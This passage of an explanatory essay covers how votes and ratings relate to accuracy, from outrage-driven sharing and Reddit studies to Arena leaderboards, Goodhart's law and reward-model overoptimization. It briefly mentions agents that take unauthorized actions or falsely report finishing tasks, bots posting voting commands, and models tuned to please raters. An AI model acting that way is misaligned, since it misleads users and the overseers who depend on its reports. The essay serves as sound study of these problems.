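False posts are often more emotional than true ones, so it is hard to tell whether readers are responding to the falsehood or the emotion. The American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025) cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional argument in health misinformation than in factual information.

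*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that separates the effect of outrage from that of falsehood. The researchers showed 730 Americans 20 news headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had judged true or false. They chose some headlines of each type to provoke outrage, meaning anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong, and others to provoke little. People said they were more likely to share the outrageous headlines, both true and false. A headline's truth made no detectable difference to how likely they said they were to share it.

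Another 745 people rated the accuracy of headlines. On average they could tell true from false, and outrage had no detectable effect on this ability. Readers therefore seem able to spot some falsehoods, but this didn't show up in what people said they would share. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual shares, and the two tasks had different participants, but this is the most direct evidence that sensationalism can affect sharing even when accuracy doesn't.

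The same researchers also studied more than a million links on Facebook and about 44,500 tweets. Links to unreliable sites drew more angry reactions on Facebook and more outraged replies on Twitter. The Twitter result held when they compared links from reliable and unreliable sites that the same users had posted. Angrier reactions went along with more sharing for both kinds of source. So false news may do well on some platforms largely because more of it is outrageous. On Facebook, links that drew more anger were also shared more often by people who hadn't opened them, and those people could hardly have noticed an error in the article. (Other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern.)

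However, the Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), a short summary of the same research, points out that algorithms may promote an article even if users are angry at it for containing misinformation. An operator who counts every reaction as a vote in favor would also mistake anger for approval.

Negative wording has been tested in a much larger set of experiments. The website Upworthy routinely showed visitors different headlines for the same story, chosen at random, and recorded how many people clicked. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed 12,448 of these tests, with about 2.8 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise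 the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Since the story stayed the same within each test, the effect came from the wording and not from worse news.

Words associated with sadness raised clicks, but moral words and words associated with fear lowered them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect. This seems to conflict with the outrage experiment. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because clicks are private, while people share things partly to show others their views.

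Another possible reason is that a headline can make readers angry without using angry words, as a calm report that a charity director stole from sick children might. Robertson and colleagues counted words, whereas McLoughlin and colleagues chose headlines for the reactions they would provoke. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a survey of research, describes work by Deng and Chau in which readers became skeptical of news that contained angry language. In an exploratory part of the Upworthy analysis, however, combinations of emotions that included outrage were associated with more clicks.

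A vote on Reddit falls between these two behaviors. It is anonymous, like a click, but the voter has usually seen at least the headline and may have read the whole post. It is risky to assume that either effect is as large for votes.

### What highly upvoted comments have in common

Most of what people upvote isn't news. For *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024), Goyal, Lambert and colleagues collected 16,000 comments from 80 Reddit boards, half from around 2016 and half from 2022. Every comment scored above the 95th percentile for its board. The researchers gave each one to the language model GPT-4o, along with the comment it replied to, and asked for up to three keywords explaining why it deserved its upvotes. They then grouped the keywords into "values".

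Humor appeared on all 80 boards in the earlier sample, and on every board except r/legaladvice in 2022. Being "relatable" appeared on 77 boards in the earlier sample and 75 in 2022. The model applied each of these labels to more than 40% of the comments. Accuracy was much less common. It was not among the widely shared values in the earlier sample, and in 2022 it appeared on between 20 and 60 boards.

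Voters may care about accuracy more often than these labels suggest. GPT-4o judged the text without checking any facts, and it might give a correct answer to a tax question the label "helpful" rather than one about accuracy. The researchers also didn't extract values from low-scoring comments, so humor might be just as common in those. Two people reviewed a sample of the model's labels and found that 77% fit the comment.

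The researchers compared high- and low-scoring comments on one quality, "prosociality", which combined supportiveness, agreement and politeness. On most boards with a statistically significant result (76% in the earlier sample and 82% in 2022), the more prosocial comments were less likely to score highly. But in the earlier sample, r/science was among the few boards where they were much more likely to score highly. Pooling votes from every board would hide these differences.

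### What to expect when the author is a machine

If people vote on AI-written posts as they do on human ones, funny and relatable posts should do well almost everywhere. Novel claims and posts that provoke outrage should also do well on boards about news and politics. Accuracy alone should have a small effect, which could be positive on some boards and negative on others. The studies don't support a more precise forecast, because only the two Reddit studies measured scores, and neither was a randomized experiment.

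This prediction assumes that readers react to a text the same way regardless of who wrote it. It also assumes that AI errors resemble human falsehoods, which is doubtful. People often invent or exaggerate stories to attract attention, so their falsehoods can be novel and outrageous. A language model that gets a date wrong or makes up a citation may produce something dull. Readers would have little reason to reward the error, but they would also be less likely to notice it. If the operator asked the model for posts that provoke strong reactions, its false posts might look much more like human ones.

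Forums where people can only vote also lack written corrections from readers, which may have helped true posts on Reddit. Someone who spots a false claim on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 can downvote it but isn't supposed to reply with a link to a fact-check, so later readers see only a slightly lower score. The favorable Reddit result is therefore the least likely to carry over to these forums, unless the operator adds another way to show corrections.

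## How people rate text written by machines

Some Reddit users post comments that a language model wrote for them, usually without saying so. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) compared the scores of such comments with those of human-written ones on 51 popular boards between 2022 and 2024. It mostly found no clear difference, but where there was one, the machine-written comments nearly always scored higher.

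### Unlabeled comments and stories

The researchers used a program called Fast-DetectGPT to find the machine-written comments. It uses a small language model to calculate how probable a text is, word by word, and compares that with the probability of slightly altered versions. Text from a language model is usually distinctly more probable than its altered versions, because the model picked likely words. People choose less likely words, so altering their text changes its probability less.

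Detectors like this do badly on short texts, so La Cava and colleagues kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left about 9 million of 38 million. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector gave it a probability of 99% or more. A 95% threshold would have about doubled the number of machine-written comments. The "human" group therefore probably contains a fair amount of AI text, and the machine group contains the comments that look most like AI.

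They then compared human and machine-written comments from the same board in the same month, which gave 102 comparisons with at least 50 comments of each kind. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 random samples of human comments, each as large as the machine group, and tested whether each sample's scores differed from the machine group's. They accepted a difference if more than half of the samples showed it. They found a difference in 26 comparisons, and the machine-written comments scored higher in all of them except r/worldnews in June 2023. Chance would produce a handful of such differences at most, and wouldn't favor one side so heavily.

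The differences were modest, though. Ten of the 26 cases came from r/relationship_advice, where the average effect size was 0.28. The effect size is the chance that a random machine-written comment outscores a random human one, minus the chance of the reverse. Ignoring ties, an effect of 0.28 means the machine-written comment would score higher about 64% of the time.

It's hard to say what caused this. The machine-written comments were longer, averaging 335 words against 264 on boards where people seek information. The researchers matched comments only by board and month, so the two groups may also have differed in topic, how well known the commenters were, or timing. Someone with a chatbot can post a long reply within a minute of a thread opening, and early comments have longer to collect votes. Seven of the favorable cases came from r/teenagers, where some of the text the detector flagged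 is older than ChatGPT, lacks punctuation and repeats itself. La Cava and colleagues attribute it to older text generators, but some could be people pasting the same joke over and over.

Nobody checked whether any of these comments were true. About 6% of the long comments on r/askscience in July 2023 were probably machine-written, and we can't tell from their scores how many gave the right answer. The study gives fairly clear evidence that comments didn't lose many votes for having a recognizable AI style, at least through 2024.

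*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment with fiction. The researchers had the model GPT-4o summarize the premise of each of ten winning entries from a short-story competition, then write a new story of the same length from the summary alone. They showed the pairs to 101 people without saying where the stories came from, and people chose the machine's story as more enjoyable in 67% of the 505 votes.

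Readers usually preferred the machine's version to a story that had impressed a jury. People who defined kitsch as emotionally charged writing rated the machine's story the kitschier of the two 85% of the time, yet they still enjoyed the machine's stories more often than not. Klinge and colleagues think this happens because training models on human ratings favors whatever has mass appeal. The sample was small, with ten pairs of stories from a single model, but the result fits an earlier study they describe, in which Porter and Machery found that readers preferred AI poems to famous human ones because the AI poems were easier to understand.

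### What changes when readers know or suspect

Labeling text as AI-generated makes people somewhat more skeptical of it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income in the style of a BBC page. A random half saw a version that ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's average accuracy rating by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and people's interest in learning more about the policy by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy.

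The text was the same with and without the label, so the drop in perceived accuracy did not reflect actual accuracy. The drop may be temporary. Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label's effect on them was much smaller (roughly 0.08 points, compared with 0.24 for the others). Wang and colleagues ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the technology, and far more people use it now. Some earlier experiments they cite found no effect on credibility or quality.

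The survey measured interest rather than votes, but it gives some idea of how people might vote. On a forum where bots write everything, every post effectively carries the same label, so readers might vote less generously overall, but this shouldn't change the order of the posts much. On a forum that mixes labeled AI posts with human ones, even a small penalty for the label could push accurate AI posts below less accurate human ones.

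Readers have to guess whether unlabeled content was made by AI. On r/RealOrAI, people post images and videos and ask the community whether they are real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) studied 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer and revealed it later. The community's overall verdict was right 72.3% of the time, compared with 58% for calling everything real, so the discussion helped moderately.

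The community was more likely to call a real item AI-generated (55 of 166, or 33%) than to miss an AI item (24 of 119, or 20%). Over the year, the odds of its wrongly flagging a real item rose by about 16% a month. Overall accuracy didn't change significantly, because the community also seemed to be catching more of the AI items. Its members had come to the board to look for fakes, so ordinary readers presumably catch fewer, and text may be harder or easier to judge than pictures. Still, if readers downvote whatever they suspect of being AI, some of those downvotes will go to human authors.

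### How a vote between two chatbots becomes a rating

Much of what we know about how people vote on AI text comes from Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project named Chatbot Arena and later went by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads two models' answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

This removes most of the problems with ordinary forum scores. Voters can't see how anyone else voted, so there is no herding, and there is no front page where a lucky answer could collect extra votes. Some bias remains. In its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena reports that people favored the model on the left in a new type of vote introduced in 2026, and that it now corrects for this. Even so, an Arena rating measures appeal alone about as closely as public voting can.

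Counting wins wouldn't be fair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead uses a standard method called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a rating $R$ and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Arena first discards some votes, including those from conversations in which the user tried to get a model to reveal its name. A computer then finds the ratings that make the remaining votes most likely.

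The gaps between models are smaller than the rankings might suggest. In a snapshot from 2026, Arena gave Claude Fable 5 a rating of 1506 and a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, a rating of 1317. By the formula, voters would prefer Claude's answer about 75% of the time. GLM-5.3-Flash had a rating of 1475, and voters would prefer Claude's answer to its answer only 54% of the time, though it cost about $0.21 per million tokens and Claude cost $40. We can't tell from these numbers whether the cheaper model is nearly as good or whether voters mostly ask questions that both can answer.

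### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024 some of the rankings looked odd to regular users. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people found more useful. The group that ran the site investigated in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) by adding style to the model. In their version, the log-odds that A beats B are

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots$$

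Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths (the ratings $R$ on a different scale), each $z$ is a difference in style between the two answers, and each $\gamma$ is how much that difference sways voters. The style features were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, $z$ is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their combined length, then rescaled. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

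Length mattered by far the most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z$ is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists was higher (0.111) when the analysis left out length, probably because answers with lists also tend to be long.

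The adjustment estimates how the vote would have gone if both answers had the same style. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, and its answers are typically one unit longer. A's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1, which includes a factor of about 1.28 for length. Dividing that out leaves odds of 1.17 to 1, so A would win about 54% of the time at equal length. On the real leaderboard, adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

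LMSYS acknowledges that these are correlations. A long answer may win because it explains more, and then the adjustment takes away credit the model deserves. The adjustment also adds no information about accuracy. The effects vary with the task, too. In August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting its ranking of chatbots that search the web, because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

In a later analysis, Arena also considered the number of emojis in each answer and its tone, which another language model rated on a five-class scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun. These win rates don't account for which models wrote the answers,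 so part of the pattern could be due to better models writing more positive answers. But a positive tone still had a strong effect in the regression, which does account for the model.

Warmth seems to help chatbots more than it helps human commenters. On most Reddit boards where Goyal and colleagues found a significant relationship, supportive and polite comments were less likely to score highly. This may be because Arena voters are rating a chatbot that was nice to them, while most Reddit voters are bystanders. But La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments on advice boards expressed more support and appreciation than human ones, and those comments did well most often on r/relationship_advice, where most voters are also bystanders. The difference in who votes therefore can't be the full explanation.

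Neither analysis controls for how confident an answer sounds or whether it agrees with the user. Both traits probably affect votes. If so, their effect remains in the adjusted ratings of the models that show them most, where it looks like quality. Agreement in particular becomes a bigger concern once developers train models to please raters.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the dispute over the leaderboard

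In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that had ranked near the top of Arena. The version voters had rated wasn't the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, Arena's operators described the rated version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. They also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed their rules.

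The experimental version was one of the models that fell in the rankings when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis, so its style probably accounted for some of its success. Voters preferred its answers, so this didn't require any cheating in the voting.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release. They argued that a few large companies could test many versions, publish only the best score and receive far more of the site's data than others did. The paper discloses that some of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. That is a reason to read their recommendations with some care, but their counts come from about 2 million battles and don't depend on their motives.

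A company that publishes only the best of many scores can gain points through luck. If 27 equally good variants each get 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's current rules, each rating will have a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest will be about 22 points too high on average. That helps in a close race, but it only raises the expected win rate from 50% to 53%. With 3,000 votes each, the highest rating would be about 13 points too high.

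In its reply, Arena similarly estimated the effect at about 11 points with 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes come in after the release. It said the gains of 100 points or more in one of the paper's charts came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise. Arena seems to be right about the size of this effect.

However, new votes remove only the luck in a variant's score. A company that tests 27 variants also learns which style voters like, and the winner will keep that advantage no matter how many more people vote. Arena argues that helping companies find their best models is part of a good benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable if "best" means the one people prefer, but the same process makes the rating more misleading for a buyer who takes it as a sign of accuracy.

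The two sides also disagreed about data. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result is little evidence about human voters. The objection is fair, but results from a judge that imitates human preferences are still some evidence about those preferences.

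Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena said open models accounted for 40.9% of its statistics, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. But Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with public weights but private training data or code. Together these make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a more sweeping criticism, concluding that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find answers, not how well models perform in long and consequential tasks. The claim about tasks is hard to dispute for votes on a single pair of answers. The claim about persuasion goes further than the evidence cited for it. Singh and colleagues didn't measure persuasion, so "appealing" would be a safer word than "persuasive".

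### Arena in late 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' suggestions. Since September 2025 it has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the votes came from private testing, and the label stays until enough new people have voted. Under the current rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that gets a score listed before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. This rule would have covered a case like Maverick's if it had existed in early 2025.

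Companies can still test several variants in private and withdraw the results they don't like. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, but it doesn't. Arena now also has a large business to protect. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it launched a ranking of AI agents that also uses people's behavior, such as whether they download the file an agent made or ask it to try again. In October it added an "Alignment Index", which tracks how often agents take unauthorized actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. A user who likes an answer may never notice a false attribution, so a preference vote is a poor way to detect one.

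### Errors that raters miss

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to judge the reply. They can run code to see whether it works, but checking an answer about a medieval treaty means looking it up, which is more work than the one click it takes to vote. They can, however, see at a glance how long and how friendly an answer is.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Some raters may have noticed the factual errors but minded them less than they minded a short answer, so the result doesn't prove that raters overlooked the errors. The distinction makes no practical difference to someone using the ratings to choose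 a model.

The experiment is old for this field, and today's models make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler than the ones Wu and Aji planted, and the prose around them is better. Raters probably haven't become much better at spotting them.

A small advantage in style can outweigh an error that few people notice. Suppose a false answer is one unit longer than a correct one, so that 56% of voters who miss the error prefer the false answer, while everyone who notices it votes for the correct one. The false answer still wins unless more than about 11% of voters notice the error. If its advantage is the 64% that very positive answers had over neutral ones, about 22% would have to notice.

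Some experienced users have suspected that this happens on Arena. The Decoder quotes one who complained that small models "with little to no real-world knowledge" appeared near the top of the ranking, while Claude 3.5, which he found among the strongest for everyday use, ranked much lower. His impression is anecdotal, but it matches the direction in which the style adjustment moved the models.

When McLoughlin and colleagues asked people specifically about accuracy, however, people could on average tell true headlines from false ones. Arena instead asks people which answer is better, which encourages them to weigh accuracy against other qualities they like. Raters might also judge accuracy better when the text comes with sources they can open, as the fact-checking notes on X do.

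Knowing the subject should also help voters. Since November 2025, Arena has had a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up about 5.5% of all prompts. The people who write them probably catch more mistakes than the average visitor, but the ranking is still based only on which answer they preferred.

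## What picking the top-voted posts does to accuracy

An operator who keeps only the top-voted post from a large batch usually hopes it is also one of the more accurate ones. That depends on how closely scores follow accuracy and how many posts were competing.

To put numbers on this, take a post's accuracy to be the share of its factual claims that are true. Measure both accuracy $A$ and score $S$ in standard deviations from the average post, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. If the two are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and average accuracy changes in a straight line with score), then

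$$A = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

where $E$ is the part of accuracy that has nothing to do with the score. Picking the highest score leaves $E$ at its average of zero, so the expected accuracy of the winner among $n$ posts is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{top}}] = r\,m_n$$

Here $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses values from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

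| Posts competing | $m_n$ | Winner's accuracy if $r = +0.2$ | Winner's accuracy if $r = -0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.31 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.65 | −0.32 |

These two correlations are only illustrative. No study seems to have measured $r$ for AI-written posts that people vote on, and studies of human posts differ even on its sign.

Suppose that 80% of the claims in an average post are true, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The top-voted post among 1,000 would then average 86.5% true claims with the positive correlation and 76.8% with the negative one. Even with $r = +0.2$, the top-voted post would be less accurate than the average post about one time in four.

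Votes this weakly related to accuracy are a poor substitute for fact-checking. An operator who fact-checked three random posts and kept the most accurate would get +0.85 on average, compared with +0.65 from picking the top-voted post out of 1,000.

### Luck weakens the link, but taste can reverse it

Suppose a post's score is its appeal plus luck, and the luck has nothing to do with its content. Luck spreads the scores out without changing how appeal and accuracy vary together, so the correlation shrinks:

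$$r_{\text{score}} = r_{\text{appeal}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var(appeal)}}{\text{Var(appeal)} + \text{Var(luck)}}}$$

The square root is the correlation between the score and appeal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) derives this correlation for any measure that equals a goal plus independent error. If luck accounts for half of the score's variance, the factor is about 0.71. A correlation of +0.2 then shrinks to +0.14, and one of −0.1 to −0.07. With 1,000 posts, the winner's expected accuracy changes from +0.65 to +0.46, or from −0.32 to −0.23.

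The factor is never negative, so luck of this kind can't turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The experiments with random early votes suggest that luck has a large effect on many scores, but that alone doesn't mean that votes favor false posts. (An operator who calculates $r$ from real scores has already included the luck and shouldn't discount it again.)

A taste for error can reverse the sign, even among voters who also value accuracy. Say that one extra standard deviation of accuracy raises a post's appeal by 0.1, that one of vividness raises it by 0.4, and that accuracy and vividness have a correlation of −0.5. If appeal also has a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with accuracy is

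$$0.1 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = -0.1$$

Collecting more votes reduces luck, but in this case it makes the selection worse, because the correlation moves from −0.07 back toward −0.1.

Herding counts as luck only if the early votes that start it are unrelated to the content, as they are when researchers cast them at random. On a real forum, the first voters choose what to upvote. If people who browse new posts like lurid ones more than later readers do, herding makes later votes reflect that taste. A false post may also collect upvotes for an hour before anyone finds the mistake, and those upvotes then influence readers who might otherwise have judged it more harshly.

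Herding can also differ by topic, as it seemed to in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues. Most early votes are upvotes, so stronger herding on politics, for example, would raise the scores of political posts. If those posts were less accurate than others, picking the top-voted posts would select inaccurate ones more often.

### More posts for the same readers

Few publishers would pay a hundred writers for the same article and print only the most popular version, but a language model can write a hundred versions for very little money. An operator can therefore choose from a much larger $n$, which strengthens selection in the direction given by the sign of $r$. But the effect of each additional post shrinks quickly. With ten billion posts, $m_n$ is only about 6.45, roughly twice its value for 1,000.

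Adding posts can also make votes less informative, because the same number of readers is split among more posts. Suppose there are 10,000 readers and each sees one post. Suppose also that $r$ would be +0.2 without luck, and that luck accounts for half of the variance in posts' average votes when each post has 100 readers. With 10 posts, each gets 1,000 readers, luck matters little, and the winner's expected accuracy is +0.29. With 100 posts, it rises to +0.35. With 1,000 posts, each gets only 10 readers, and the winner's expected accuracy falls to +0.20, which is lower than with 10 posts.

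The same thing can happen to expert checking. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that evaluators stop checking when the effort of telling good work from bad outweighs the benefit they expect. Cao gives the example of the security program of cURL, an open-source software project. AI-generated reports made up about 20% of its submissions in 2025, and the share of all reports that were valid fell to roughly 5%. Cao also cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. At least 50 of them contained made-up citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Voters who spend a few seconds on each post are unlikely to do better.

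### Goodhart's law

The general problem of selecting on a proxy is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which this can happen:

- **Regressional:** Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever else affects it. With $r = +0.2$, the winner of 1,000 posts has a score 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its accuracy is only 0.65 above.
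- **Extremal:** The proxy works in the ordinary range but fails at extreme values. Posts with vivid details may usually be better researched, while the most vivid post of all is a hoax.
- **Causal:** The operator changes something that goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. If accurate posts tend to contain links, telling the bots to add links may raise scores without making anything more accurate.
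- **Adversarial:** Someone with other aims exploits the proxy, like the Moltbook agents that posted ready-made voting commands.

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with any imperfect proxy, but it is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that Bayesian reasoning can largely deal with it. Here, that means expecting top-voted posts to be less accurate than their scores suggest, and discounting scores more heavily when they are based on few votes. Regressional Goodhart still makes scores a poor guide to which of the top-voted posts is most accurate. If $r$ is +0.2 across all posts, it is only about +0.06 within the top 1%.

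Extremal Goodhart is harder to predict because an operator usually measures $r$ on ordinary posts. Suppose one post in 1,000 is a hoax with a score 5 standard deviations above average and accuracy 3 below, and that $r = +0.2$ among the rest. The correlation across all posts is still about +0.18, and a sample of 500 posts would probably contain no hoaxes. But a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and when it does, a hoax nearly always wins. The winner's expected accuracy is about 1.7 standard deviations below average.

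Occasional, very large strokes of luck can also make votes a poor guide to accuracy among top posts. Such luck seems likely on forums where a few posts get most of the votes. Suppose $r$ is +0.2, but one post in 100, chosen at random, gets a huge boost of unpredictable size. The winner's expected accuracy rises to about +0.31 with around 20 posts, falls to +0.18 with 100, and is practically zero with 1,000, because the winner is then almost always the luckiest post. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a similar pattern in a model of repeated selection, in which the survivors' average skill could first rise and then fall.

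El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when extreme luck is common enough, the correlation can become negative among the top scores. The rule that luck can't reverse the sign still holds, because it is about the correlation across all posts. The highest-scoring posts may be less accurate than those just below them without being worse than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of the goal and extreme enough, ever stricter selection brings the expected result back to the average but not below it. For selection to push accuracy below average, the error has to be related to the content, as it was with the hoaxes.

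### Over-optimizing a reward model

The best-known measurements of this problem come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests needed, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it label which answer scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

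The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's scores kept rising. One method the researchers tested was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For this method, the gain in gold reward closely followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

$d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If the peak came when choosing from 100 answers, the formula implies that about 44% of that peak gain would be gone when choosing from 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

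Normally distributed luck can't explain the fall, because a higher proxy score would then always mean a higher gold reward on average. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

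The gold model predicted what people would prefer, so the experiment didn't measure accuracy. It shows that an operator who selects too hard on an imperfect prediction of appeal can end up with less appealing posts. Any gap between appeal and accuracy is an additional problem.

A newer result helps with the question of how many votes an operator needs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows in proportion to

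$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used for training and $K$ is the allowed distance from the original model ($d^2$ in the notation above). When comparisons are the limiting factor, going from 1,000 to a million of them raises this limit by only about 41%. The formula also implies that an operator should select harder only as the votes accumulate, since pushing $K$ far beyond $\log M$ adds no achievable gain and risks over-optimization.

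Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, prompts from Arena and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root formula fitted the results well, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxies. In some tests, the researchers added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, and the peak reward still followed roughly the same curve. That fits the distinction between luck and bias, because the noise didn't favor any particular kind of answer.

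### Choosing once and training repeatedly

Choosing once can only pick a post the model has already written, while training changes what the model writes next, so its effects can build up. Suppose the correlation between votes and accuracy is $r = -0.1$ and an operator has 1,000 posts. Choosing the top-voted post lowers accuracy by 0.32 standard deviations on average. Now suppose the operator instead splits the posts into ten rounds of 100 and after each round trains the model until its average post is like that round's winner. If the correlation and the spread stay the same, accuracy falls by 0.25 standard deviations per round, or 2.5 in total.

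Real training wouldn't copy the winner that completely. But if even a fifth of each change carried over, accuracy would fall by 0.5, and the fall would affect the average post, not just a single winner. If the correlation were positive, gains in accuracy would build up in the same way. The correlation is unlikely to stay the same for ten rounds, however, because the model's ordinary posts come to resemble what used to be extreme ones. An $r$ measured on the original posts may then no longer apply to anything the model writes.

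Collecting new ratings between rounds helps with part of this. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model over four rounds, again with a larger reward model in place of people. In each round they collected preferences on the latest answers, trained a new reward model and optimized against it. Over-optimization decreased, especially when they kept the data from all earlier rounds, but some remained after the fourth. For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round. Models that continued from a badly over-optimized early round often failed to recover. Restarting from the original model each round was safer but limited how far training could optimize the model.

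New ratings correct the reward model's errors in predicting what raters like, but they don't correct the raters' mistakes about what is true. If people prefer a certain kind of false post, a reward model trained on more of their votes will predict that preference more accurately.

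## What happens when models are trained on votes and reactions

Developers were already using votes to choose training text when GPT-2 came out. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on WebText, a collection of millions of web pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. OpenAI took that score as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting, "whether educational or funny". According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the company needed about 40 gigabytes of good text, and Reddit users had in effect already sorted it. So the bots on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 had learned from pages Reddit's voters helped choose before disumbrationist trained them on any board.

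A score of 3 is a low threshold. The median post in Glenski and Weninger's experiment finished with a score of 2, so one or two chance votes could easily decide whether a page got into GPT-2's training data. This probably did little harm, because the filter mainly had to keep out junk and GPT-2's training didn't reward it for writing what got votes.

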